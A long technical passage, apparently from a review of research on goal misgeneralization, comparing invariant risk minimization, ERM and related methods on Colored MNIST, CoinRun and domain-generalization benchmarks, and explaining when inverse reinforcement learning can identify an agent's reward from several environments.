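Kamath and colleagues are much more optimistic, showing that two environments can be enough for some families of environments. Suppose a number θ determines the environment, for example by setting the share of images whose colour doesn't match the label. Suppose also that there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and that the probability of each combination is an *analytic* function of θ, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, as with polynomials and exponentials. Then for almost any two values of θ, a predictor that is invariant in both environments is invariant across the whole family.

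For any representation, the proof compares the average label for a given feature value at two settings of the parameter that varies across environments. The difference is an analytic function of the two settings, so it is either always zero or zero only for exceptional pairs, which a random draw has probability zero of hitting. When there are finitely many inputs, representations can group them in only finitely many ways, so the exceptional pairs for all representations combined still have probability zero. The two-bit version of Colored MNIST is a family of this kind, which helps explain why two environments can be enough there.

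This result is consistent with the example with two unstable features, where the environments also vary smoothly but two of them weren't enough. The inputs in that example are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible blends. Each blend fails for almost every pair of environments, but every pair has some blend that passes. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), it is the equal blend, and for another pair it would be a different one.

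Kamath and colleagues extend their result to infinitely many inputs, but the proof then requires training environments that fill part of the range, such as every setting of the dial between two values. For the linear version of IRM, on which IRMv1 is based, their proof requires this even when there are only finitely many inputs.

If the probabilities are only continuous in θ, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a family in which θ runs from 0 to 1 and the training environments include every value below a quarter. Some predictor is invariant across all of these environments but not across the rest of the family. This is possible because a continuous function, unlike an analytic one, is not determined everywhere by its values on a short interval.

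Assuming that game levels form an analytic family would be risky, because the programs that generate them can contain rules such as "from level 100 onwards, put the coin somewhere else". No amount of data from the first 99 levels would reveal that rule. This is again an inference from the mathematics, as Kamath and colleagues don't discuss games.

### Limited data and random environments

These results mostly assume unlimited data. With a finite sample, every relation varies a little by chance, so any useful predictor is extremely unlikely to be exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments in which the linear version of IRM finds the right predictor. When they change the error rates by half a percentage point or less, as sampling might, the method returns a predictor that always outputs zero. IRMv1 could be more robust because its penalty tolerates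 small violations, but too large a penalty would bring the problem back.

Even if two environments contain enough information, a computer may not be able to extract it in reasonable time. Gu and colleagues show that, unless P equals NP, the error of any computationally efficient method can fall arbitrarily slowly as the data grows. This is a worst-case result, like their proof that finding a stable set is NP-hard.

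Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, studies how the number of environments affects the amount of data needed from each. For ordinary training on pooled data, his criterion has the form

N ≥ a/E + b

where N is the number of examples per environment, and a and b depend on the desired accuracy and the flexibility of the model. Adding environments reduces the data needed from each, but never below b. So a trainer can't make up for tiny samples just by collecting them from more places. Zheng's bound on the error in new environments also has a term for how much they differ from the training ones. More data from the same environments doesn't reduce this term, and it can be large when a cue reverses.

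Another approach treats environments as random draws from a population. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume only that some rule in the class under consideration has a reasonably low error in every environment. They show that a learner must then sample about D/γ environments, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a rule that does almost as well in all but a small fraction γ of the population. D, which they call the *domain shattering dimension*, is the size of the largest collection of environments such that, for every subset, some rule does well on that subset and badly on the rest.

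The estimate can't be improved much in general, because there is a nearly matching lower bound. D is at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is. The result therefore covers both linear and nonlinear rules, as long as the class has finite VC dimension.

Their algorithm chooses the rule whose worst error across the sampled environments is lowest, without looking for invariance. This rule can differ from the one ERM chooses. Suppose one rule is wrong 30 percent of the time in every environment, while another is never wrong in half the environments and wrong 50 percent of the time in the others. ERM chooses the second rule because its average error is only 25 percent, but their algorithm chooses the first because its worst error is 30 percent instead of 50.

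This guarantee is narrower than IRM's because it covers only new draws from the same population. If the coin is away from the wall in only 1 percent of the level families in the population, a rule that fails in every such family can still meet the guarantee with γ set to 1 percent. A learner that sampled 50 families at random would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing none with the coin away from the wall.

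### What counts as a different environment

Adding environments helps only if they vary in the right directions. In the example with two unstable features, suppose the training environments have means (3, 0), (0, 3), (1.5, 1.5) and a hundred other pairs that add up to 3. The equal blend has a mean of 2.12 in every one, so the extra environments reveal no more about it than the original two did. Adding a single environment with means (3, 1) changes the blend's mean and shows that it is unstable. The theorems exclude arrangements like the first because they would almost never arise by chance, but designers choose environments deliberately, and may generate them all with one piece of software that keeps the same relation fixed.

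In all of Langosco and colleagues' original CoinRun training levels, the coin was at the right-hand end, so the levels count as only one environment for separating the coin from the wall, however much else varied. ICP's identifiability theorems likewise depend on which variables the environments disturb, and sometimes one well-chosen intervention is enough for identification.

How much the environments differ may matter too. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that large differences between training environments can lead even ERM to a nearly invariant predictor. In the paper's regression example, the inputs are a cause and an effect of the target, and the noise in the target has a variance of 1. By the paper's approximate formula, ERM gives the effect a weight of about 0.36 when the effect's own noise has variances of 1, 2 and 3 in three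 environments. The weight falls to about 0.10 when the variance ranges from 1 to 30 across thirty environments.

ERM puts less weight on the effect when the effect is a noisier predictor of the target. By the same formula, a single environment with a variance of 30 would reduce the weight to 0.03, so the example doesn't show that differences between environments are responsible for the reduction.

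Their experiment on Colored MNIST has a similar complication. They compare the usual pair of training environments, in which colour fails to match the label in 10 and 20 percent of images, with a pair in which it fails in 10 and 50 percent, and report that performance improves with the degree of shift. But in the second pair, colour matches the label only 70 percent of the time overall. If shape still matches it 75 percent of the time, as in the original task, shape is the better predictor and ERM may already favour it.

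Other methods supply the missing directions more directly. *GRIT* (2025) uses pairs of examples to estimate which directions a predictor should ignore, and the pairs don't have to reproduce the conditions the predictor will face later. In a game, a pair might be two versions of a level that differ only in the position of the wall. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that a learner with some access to the new environment can need much less from it if the same unknown projection of the features links the old and new environments.

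These methods require either examples of changes that should make no difference or some access to the new environment. A proxy that nobody has thought of is harder to deal with. When an agent sees a game as pixels, nobody knows d_e, the number of unstable features, so a trainer can't check whether there are more environments than that. The best option may be to vary as many aspects of the levels as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant, while making sure that the reward still tracks the intended goal.

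## Failures that more environments do not repair

In one very simple task, the practical form of IRM does worse than ERM in a new environment, and infinitely many training environments of the same sort would not change that.

### The gap between IRM and its linear form

Kamath and colleagues found this case by changing the numbers in their two-bit version of Colored MNIST. They describe each environment by a pair (α, β), where α is the share of images whose shape disagrees with the label and β is the share whose colour disagrees with it. They train on (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25) and test on (0.1, 0.9), where colour usually disagrees with the label. Shape is the better predictor in both training environments, unlike in the original task. Shape, colour and label each take the value +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error.

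| Method | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear form relies on colour even more than ERM does. All three rules still give the same yes-or-no answers, which are right 90 percent of the time in every environment, so relying on colour distorts only the confidence of the predictions. That could matter a lot if a rule's output served as an agent's reward. The linear form predicts 0.96 when shape and colour are both positive, but only 0.29 when the colour is negative, so an agent could more than triple its reward by changing the colour.

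The linear form fails because it tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error, while full IRM compares the average label at every feature value. In both training environments, the linear form's rule is slightly too confident for some combinations of shape and colour and not confident enough for others. These mistakes cancel in the single number that the linear form tests.

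Léon Bottou, one of IRM's authors, supplied the algebra. Write the rule as w₁·shape + w₂·colour, with a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The linear form's condition is then

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

The two training environments have the same a but different values of b, so subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, which gives the right rule (or the useless rule that always predicts zero), or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625 and w₂ is about ±0.33. In the second case, neither weight depends on b, so these extra rules satisfy the condition in every environment with α = 0.1, and adding more such environments cannot rule them out.

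More environments can only change which permitted rule has the lowest average error. The rule with a positive weight on colour has the lowest average error as long as β stays below 0.28 in every training environment, however many there are. Collecting one reversed environment with β = 0.9 would raise the average β to 0.45, and the linear form would then use shape alone.

The extra rules exist only when α is below about 0.146 (or above 0.854), which is why the original task, with α = 0.25, doesn't show the problem. Increasing λ doesn't help either, because it moves IRMv1 from ERM's answer towards the linear form's and so increases reliance on colour. Neural networks reproduced the failure only in part. When Kamath and colleagues trained them on images with these error rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but did about as well. The failure was clearer in a network that processed shape and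 colour separately.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose holding the average feature value for a given label fixed across environments, whereas IRM fixes the average label for a given feature value. In the two-bit task, the average prediction for images labelled +1 is w₁a + w₂b. This can be the same at two values of b only if w₂ is zero, so the new condition excludes the rule that the linear form wrongly accepted. Huh and Baidya prove that a practical version finds invariant predictors in general linear problems, given enough environments, and report that it strongly outperforms IRMv1 on image tasks.

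But their principle can also fail. In the earlier example with a cause, a target and an effect, the noise in the first two has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. When the target is y, the cause averages y/2 and the effect averages y in both environments. Every linear rule therefore satisfies the principle, including one that relies almost entirely on the effect. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) Which principle is safer depends on what changes between environments, which a trainer may not know.

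### When two goals are both stable

Even full IRM can face a choice between several stable rules. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features, X₁ and X₂, that each take the value −1, 0 or 1. The average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone, in every environment. A number θ, between −1/6 and 1/3, sets how often X₂ is zero and how the two features combine, and it does so in such a way that no rule using both is stable. The losses are:

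- 0.47 for the rule based on X₁
- 0.47 + 0.09θ for the rule based on X₂

If θ is negative in all the training environments, X₂ gives the lower loss in each of them, so IRM selects it. But as θ approaches 1/3, X₂ and the prediction are almost always zero, and the loss approaches 0.5, the same as for a rule that always predicts zero. Two environments are already enough to identify every stable rule, but the wrong one has the lower training loss, and adding any number of environments with negative θ would not change IRM's choice.

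Suppose a reward has a stable relation to each of two possible goals, X₁ and X₂. IRM would choose whichever predicted the training reward better, and its output would not show that there was a second candidate. ICP returns only the variables common to every set it accepts. Here it would accept X₁ alone, X₂ alone and the empty set, so it would return nothing. A designer who wanted one of the two goals would need a reason other than stability to prefer it.

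One possible reason is that the loss should be stable. Kamath and colleagues note that requiring the joint distribution of features and label to be the same in every environment would select X₁ here. They consider this requirement too strict in general, because no useful rule can meet it when the label's frequency differs between environments. In the coin game, for example, the agent touches the coin in 90 percent of easy runs and 70 percent of hard ones, so the requirement would reject the coin even if it is the agent's goal.

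Another way to narrow the choice is an *information bottleneck*, which prefers features that carry less information. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add one to IRM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They consider tasks where the stable features completely determine the label. A linear classifier can then put a small weight on the background and still classify every training example correctly in every environment, so the invariance requirement does not exclude the background. In a new environment, a large enough change in the background could overturn the answer. The background adds information without improving accuracy, so a bottleneck removes it. They prove that this works for linear classification under restrictions on how the environments may differ, and report improvements in several experiments.

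A bottleneck could remove irrelevant scenery from a learned goal, but it wouldn't separate the coin from the wall in the original CoinRun levels, because "reached the coin" and "reached the wall" carry the same information there. Where the candidates do differ, penalizing information could favour the proxy, because proxies are often simpler. In the example with X₁ and X₂, X₂ has the lower entropy (a standard measure of information) during training but later becomes useless.

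### Small samples

In the earlier case, small sampling errors led the linear form to predict zero for everything because they left no non-zero weight on shape that was best in all three environments. The true environments all have α = 0.25, so the best weight in each is 0.5. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues changed α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, which makes the best weights 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498. A weight of zero still satisfies the invariance constraint, because multiplying a prediction of zero by anything leaves it at zero.

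More environments of the same size would make an exact requirement harder to meet, since each adds another slightly different best weight. IRMv1 avoids predicting zero only if λ isn't too large. Among rules that use shape alone, its objective is lowest at a weight near 0.5 until λ reaches roughly 7,000 (calculated here from the paper's numbers), and at zero beyond that. The penalty for the right rule shrinks with the square of the sampling error, so four times as much data would allow a λ about four times as large.

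Kamath and colleagues suggest that raising λ at a suitable rate as the amount of data grows might work. They also propose accepting a classifier whose error in each environment is within a small margin of the best, though they describe implementing this as an open challenge.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sample size affects accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images in total, IRM reached 72 percent accuracy in the new environment, compared with 69 percent for ERM and 82 percent for a model that saw only greyscale images. With 2,000 images, IRM reached 91 percent, ERM 90 percent and the greyscale model 93 percent. The extra data brought IRM much closer to the greyscale model, but it improved ERM's accuracy slightly more than IRM's.

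Zhou and colleagues also describe a computational barrier. They construct a family of problems in which one hidden direction in the data predicts the label in the same way in every environment. Two environments are enough to expose the unstable feature, and an exhaustive search can find the stable direction from a moderate amount of data. They prove that any fast method that did the same would also solve a certain sparse-recovery problem that they assume is hard. They note that this assumption doesn't follow from established results. The hard part is finding any predictive direction, which would be just as hard in a single environment, so the result gives no reason to expect that more environments would make the search easier.

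### Missing and misleading environment labels

IRM requires an environment label for each example. If the data have no such labels, someone has to divide the examples into environments, and a bad division can make the right feature look unstable.

Dividing the data by something that the target influences is especially risky. Consider the version of the coin game where human raters give the reward and a victory banner appears after they decide. Suppose half of all runs earn a reward, touching the coin matches the reward in 75 percent of runs, and the banner matches it in 85 percent, with independent errors. An analyst puts the runs with a banner in one environment and the rest in another. Among runs that touched the coin, about 94 percent earned a reward in the first environment but only about 35 percent did in the second. The coin's relation to reward therefore looks very unstable, although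 the raters used the same standard throughout.

IRM would then do no better than ERM. It compares average rewards only for feature values that occur in both environments, and the banner never has the same value in both. A rule that uses the coin and the banner together would pass automatically, and IRM would choose it because it is the most accurate. More runs wouldn't help, nor would dividing each group further. The analyst should instead divide the runs by something that comes before the reward and that the reward can't affect, such as the level's design. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is the reason ICP's guarantee excludes such divisions.)

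An algorithm can also search for environments. *CRIC* (Tang and Liu, 2024) mentions one such method, EIIL, which divides a data set to make IRM's penalty as large as possible. On Colored MNIST, an ordinary model would learn to predict the label from colour. EIIL could then put the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in another, because this division makes the model look least stable. Colour's relation to the label is completely reversed between the groups, while shape matches the label 75 percent of the time in both. IRM can then discard colour and keep shape.

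This depends on the ordinary model making the mistake the trainer wants to correct. In the two-bit task with α = 0.1, ERM mainly follows shape. The algorithm would then separate the images whose shape matches the label from those whose shape doesn't, and IRM would discard shape and keep colour. In the original CoinRun levels, the method could not help, because no division of the runs separates the coin from the wall.

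### Choosing λ and the final model

Even with good labels, a trainer has to choose λ and decide which trained model to keep. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of doing so, and each depends on an assumption about the new environment:

- Testing on held-out data from the training environments assumes that the new environment is similar to them.
- Leaving out one training environment at a time assumes that the new environment comes from the same population of environments.
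- Testing on data from the new environment assumes that the trainer already has some. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow each method 20 attempts at this, and don't consider the results a valid benchmark.

As described earlier, using held-out training data to choose a model on Colored MNIST led to one that followed colour. Holding out whole environments instead might work better for a trainer who has many, but only if at least one environment separates the goal from the proxy.

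Measuring invariance directly, to avoid needing test data, still leaves the trainer to decide how much accuracy to give up, much like choosing λ. Tang and Liu propose a measure that compares a model's average prediction in one environment with the average it would give on reweighted data from another. ERM always scores 1 and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0, but a representation that maps every input to zero also scores 0. Tang and Liu therefore recommend balancing the score against accuracy.

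### Large comparisons with ordinary training

Many papers in the 2010s reported methods that beat ERM in new environments, but they used different data sets, networks and ways of choosing settings. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common benchmark, DomainBed, with seven image data sets and nine methods, including IRM and ERM. For each data set, they held out one environment, trained on the rest and measured accuracy on the one held out. They tried 20 random settings for each method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

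They concluded that carefully implemented ERM performed as well as the best methods available. On four of the collections, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2 points higher than the best published result they cite. Some of this improvement may have come from using a larger network than most earlier work on two of these collections, but the other methods in their comparison used the larger network too.

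Later assessments mostly agree. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies suggesting that no proposed method consistently beats ERM on DomainBed or on WILDS, a similar collection of real-world data sets.

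DomainBed's procedure has critics too. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task doesn't cover the use of pretrained networks, and warns that information about the test environment may leak into training. A network pretrained on millions of varied images may have been trained on some that resemble the supposedly new environment. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) note that newer methods have raised scores dramatically by combining features from networks pretrained on web data with newly learned ones, but it isn't clear that the methods for learning across environments have themselves improved.

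### Whether the benchmarks contain reversed correlations

ERM's good results would be reassuring about goal misgeneralization only if the benchmarks contained proxies that fail in the test environment, and many apparently don't. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted that in every DomainBed collection except Colored MNIST, changing the environment alters how the images look but probably not how they relate to their labels. *OoD-Bench* (2022) calls this "diversity shift" and distinguishes it from a shift in correlations. For example, the PACS collection contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model trained on photographs may find a sketch of a dog unfamiliar, but the sketch isn't designed so that a shortcut that worked on photographs now gives the wrong answer.

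Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) tested this more systematically in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many benchmarks, models that do better on the training distribution also do better in the new environment, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". If the new environment reversed a shortcut, models that relied on it more should do better in training and worse in the new environment. The researchers derive conditions under which a benchmark can reveal reliance on shortcuts, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they audited still showed the pattern, which suggests that those data sets don't test for harmful shortcuts.

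Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of what such benchmarks can miss. A model trained to recognize a collapsed lung learned to look for a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Like the brake light in the driving example, the tube is an effect that the model treats as evidence available beforehand. The model would be least useful for patients whom doctors had not yet diagnosed.

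A benchmark may also contain harmful shortcuts that its average score doesn't reveal. In their paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set and searched for subsets of the test examples on which the models that did best on the training distribution did worst. To guard against chance, they used one group of models to choose the examples and another to check the result. In a collection of chest X-rays, the correlation between training-distribution accuracy and test accuracy was 0.86 overall, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total. In PACS, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6 percent of the images.

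The negative results don't simply reflect difficult or mislabelled images, because random subsets kept the positive correlation and subsets of the hardest examples had only a weak one. These results make it unsafe to infer from good average performance that a model has learned the intended features, though they don't identify which feature misled the models.

Colored MNIST does contain a shortcut that reverses between environments, and the type of environment added matters more than the number. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) starts with two environments where colour mostly matches the label and one where it mostly doesn't. Adding another environment where colour mostly matches leaves a large gap between typical and worst-case accuracy for all the methods compared. Adding a second reversed environment nearly closes the gap.

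IRM outperforms ERM in some tests with a known shortcut. Zhou and colleagues used two photograph collections: CelebA, where gender is a misleading clue to hair colour, and Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. They report each model's accuracy on the group of images it classifies worst.

| Method | CelebA, strong shortcut | CelebA, shortcut removed | Waterbirds, strong shortcut | Waterbirds, shortcut removed |
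|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76% | 89% | 68% | 84% |
| IRM | 82% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Group DRO | 85% | 91% | 79% | 87% |

IRM beats ERM by 6 points on both collections when the shortcut is strong, and by only 1 or 2 when the shortcut is absent from the training data. Zhou and colleagues describe the second condition as having more diverse environments, but removing the shortcut would help almost any method, including ERM. Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the groups with the largest errors and doesn't look for invariance, does best in every column.

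IRM's gains may not come from invariance. On Colored MNIST, its worst-group accuracy was 61 percent, compared with 54 percent for ERM, even when colour had the same relation to the label in every training environment. Comparing those environments could not have revealed that colour was unreliable, so the penalty must have helped in some other way.

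## Recovering an agent's reward from its behaviour in several environments

ICP could only identify a feature that an agent's behaviour follows, such as the wall. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, which is closer to a goal. It does this by assuming a rule for how the agent turns rewards into actions, and this assumption can also greatly reduce the number of environments the observer needs.

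### Many rewards for one policy

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Even an observer who knows the policy exactly can't work out the reward from one environment. For instance, if every action always earned the same reward, every policy would be optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the ambiguity exactly for an agent whose choices are partly random. The agent maximizes its expected total reward, counting a reward t steps ahead at γᵗ of its value, where γ is the *discount factor*. It also gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy, which is higher the more evenly it spreads its choices. Its best policy is then

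π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ)

V(s) is the total the agent can expect from state s, and Q(s,a) is the total if it starts with action a. Q is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Substituting this and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and v stands for the unknown V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v will do. Each choice gives a different reward for which π is the optimal policy, and no other rewards explain π. The policy shows which actions the agent prefers, but not how far it prefers them for their immediate reward and how far for what they lead to.

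Counting gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

For an invented example, suppose an agent is always on one of two squares, one with a coin and one next to a wall. It has a blue button that leaves it where it is and a red button that moves it to the other square. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The agent presses blue 80 percent of the time at the coin and red 80 percent of the time at the wall, so 80 percent of its presses lead to the coin. Here are three rewards that explain this:

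| Reward | Blue at coin | Red at coin | Blue at wall | Red at wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 2.77 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Button | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Travel | 0 | −2.77 | 0 | 2.77 |

The place reward gives the agent points for being at the coin. The button reward gives it points for pressing a particular button on each square, and the travel reward gives it points for setting off towards the coin and penalizes it for leaving. All three come from the formula, with v(coin) − v(wall) set to 2.77, 0 and −2.77 respectively and a constant added to make the numbers easier to read.

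If the observer knows that the reward depends only on where the agent is, one environment is enough to identify the reward in this example, because only the place reward has that form. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions under which this works. But the observer has to know this beforehand, because an agent with the button reward would behave identically and the observer would wrongly infer the place reward.

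### What a second environment adds

The three rewards predict different behaviour once something changes. Suppose the agent has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.9, or someone swaps the buttons so that blue moves the agent and red leaves it in place. If the agent adopts the best policy for the new conditions, the share of its presses that lead to the coin will be:

| Reward | Original | Discount factor 0.9 | Buttons swapped |
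|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 80% | 92% | 80% |
| Button | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Travel | 80% | 57% | 1.5% |

Either change distinguishes between all the rewards that explain the original policy, including the three rewards, except those that differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to every reward never affects behaviour.

Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour in two environments, or under two discount factors, determines its reward up to a constant if the two differ enough in a certain sense. In a test with 10 states and 5 actions, they first tried to recover a randomly generated reward from the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.95. The rewards they found reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong. Adding the optimal policy for a discount factor of 0.25 reduced the errors by about a factor of ten, leaving only small numerical errors.

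Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "differ enough" into a condition that is easy to check. Each environment has its own unknown v, but both must give the same reward when put into the formula. This yields one linear equation for each combination of state and action. Write P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ for the transition matrices of action a in the two environments, and I for the identity matrix. The observer puts I − γ₁P₁ₐ and I − γ₂P₂ₐ side by side and stacks the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

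rank = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states and the rank is the number of independent rows.

With two squares, the rank must be 3. For the original and swapped buttons, the matrix is:

| | v₁(coin) | v₁(wall) | v₂(coin) | v₂(wall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue at coin | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Red at coin | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue at wall | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Red at wall | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

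The two blue rows have the same sum as the two red rows, so any one row can be computed from the other three. The rows have no other linear dependence, so the rank is 3 and the pair passes.

Suppose the buttons do nothing. Whatever the agent presses, it moves to the other square half the time in one environment and one time in ten in the second. The blue and red rows are identical, so the rank is 2 and the pair of environments fails the rank test. You could add 100 to the reward for being at the coin without changing what the agent presses in either environment.

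A pair of environments can also fail when the buttons work. Suppose in one environment blue sends the agent to a random square and red always moves it to the other square. In the second, blue leaves it in place and red moves it 25 percent of the time. The rank happens to be 2 again, so the pair fails. If red moves the agent 26 percent of the time instead, the pair narrowly passes. Rolland and colleagues show how to account for such narrow margins when the observer has only estimates of the transition probabilities. By their formula, the 26 percent pair is certain to pass only if the errors in the estimated matrices are below about 0.005, compared with about 1 for the swapped buttons.

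Such coincidences seem to be rare. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. The condition also held in a grid of 100 squares where the two environments differed only in how often the agent's moves went astray.

### What the agent cannot influence

The buttons that do nothing illustrate a wider limit. Rolland and colleagues call a variable *exogenous* if its next value depends only on its present value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. If the state includes such a variable, an observer cannot identify the reward, however many environments they see the agent in. Adding a bonus to the reward for one value of the variable would not change the agent's behaviour, because its actions cannot affect whether it receives the bonus.

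The position of the coin in CoinRun is a variable of this kind, since the agent can't move the coin. So no set of levels could show whether an agent prefers levels with the coin on the left to levels with the coin on the right. Not knowing this is harmless until the agent can choose between levels. More generally, an observer can't learn from behaviour how much an agent values something it has never been able to affect, though how much the agent values it could matter a great deal if the agent later became able to affect it.

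Often an observer only needs to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for when this is possible, which holds when watching the agent in the new environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. Any reward that fits the observed environments then gives the right policy in the new one. They tested this in a grid where wind, an exogenous variable, pushed the agent. Observing four experts under different wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under other patterns, although the reward itself remained unidentifiable. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the rank was 552, below the 799 required to identify the reward, but observing two environments was still enough to predict behaviour in a third with much larger economic shocks.

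Restricting the possible rewards can make the true one identifiable again. In the investment model, the true reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed this form, they could recover the weights exactly from the two environments. To restrict the rewards in CoinRun, an observer would have to list candidates in advance, such as the coin and the wall. ICP also requires such a list, and in both cases the list might leave out the right candidate.

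### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can learn a reward quickly. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that always acts optimally, without the entropy bonus, and a reward that depends only on the state. Behaviour then says nothing about the reward's units or about a constant added to it, but these make no difference to what the agent does in any environment. The experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, and proceeds in two stages:

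1. Pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Its choices eliminate half the candidates for the best state in one experiment. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer the agent a choice between staying there for good and a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. Adjust the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. If it is indifferent when the best state has a 30 percent chance, the state's reward is 30 percent of the way from the worst to the best.

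Each experiment tests all the states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. With 100 states and an error of 1 percent, about 20 experiments are enough.

Few real experimenters have this much control. Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with different walls. They show that picking whichever maze should rule out the most rewards takes only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. One of their examples resembles the problem of separating a goal from a step towards it. An agent walks to square x by a shortest path that passes through square y, so y could be rewarding in itself or just on the way. Moving the walls shows that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and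 y is at most 4. In a test on a 10-by-10 grid, where the best square had a reward of 10, the best of many attempts to infer the rewards from a single maze had an average maximum error of more than 5.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a part that is the same in every task and a known part specific to each task. For a driver, the constant part might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task-specific part might be a reward for parking. The aim is to identify the constant part. A learner that can choose the tasks needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to do this to within an error of ε, regardless of the number of states, because it can vary the known reward in every state at once.

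A learner that can't choose the tasks can still limit its mistakes. It keeps a region of possible rewards and acts on the reward at the centre. It makes a mistake when its policy is worse than the person's by more than a tolerance ε, and it then receives a demonstration that rules out the half of the region on one side of the centre. The learner makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, where d is the number of unknown components of the reward. For ten components and a tolerance of 0.1, the explicit bound is about 1,065 mistakes. The paper also proves that some mistakes are unavoidable in the worst case.

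This bound doesn't guarantee that the learner identifies the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without finding out why the person acts that way. A long record of correct predictions is therefore weak evidence that an observer knows an agent's goal, unless the tasks were varied enough that a mistaken goal would have produced wrong predictions.

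### A reward shared by different experts

Ovinnikov and colleagues apply IRM to inverse reinforcement learning, treating each group of experts' demonstrations as an environment. This is meant to keep the learned reward from treating a popular route as part of the goal, which can happen when the demonstrations are pooled. The reward should also still work when the physics of the environment changes.

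In the simpler version, a neural network turns each state into features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The model assumes that an expert's path is exponentially more probable the higher its total reward. Ordinary training chooses the reward that makes the recorded paths most probable. Ovinnikov and colleagues add IRM's gradient penalty for each group, which here has a simple form:

minimize Σₑ [ −log-likelihoodₑ + β · ‖average features in group e − average features the model predicts‖² ]

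The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one group takes a northern route and another a southern one. The penalty discourages a feature for "being in the north" because it can't match the model's prediction in both groups, whereas a feature for progress towards the destination can.

They first tested this on a grid where three groups of experts went from the bottom left corner to the top right by different routes. The groups gave very unequal numbers of demonstrations. Ordinary training produced a reward that followed the recorded paths too closely, and a standard penalty on large weights didn't fix this. With the invariance penalty, the reward reflected all the routes. They judged these results from maps of the rewards.

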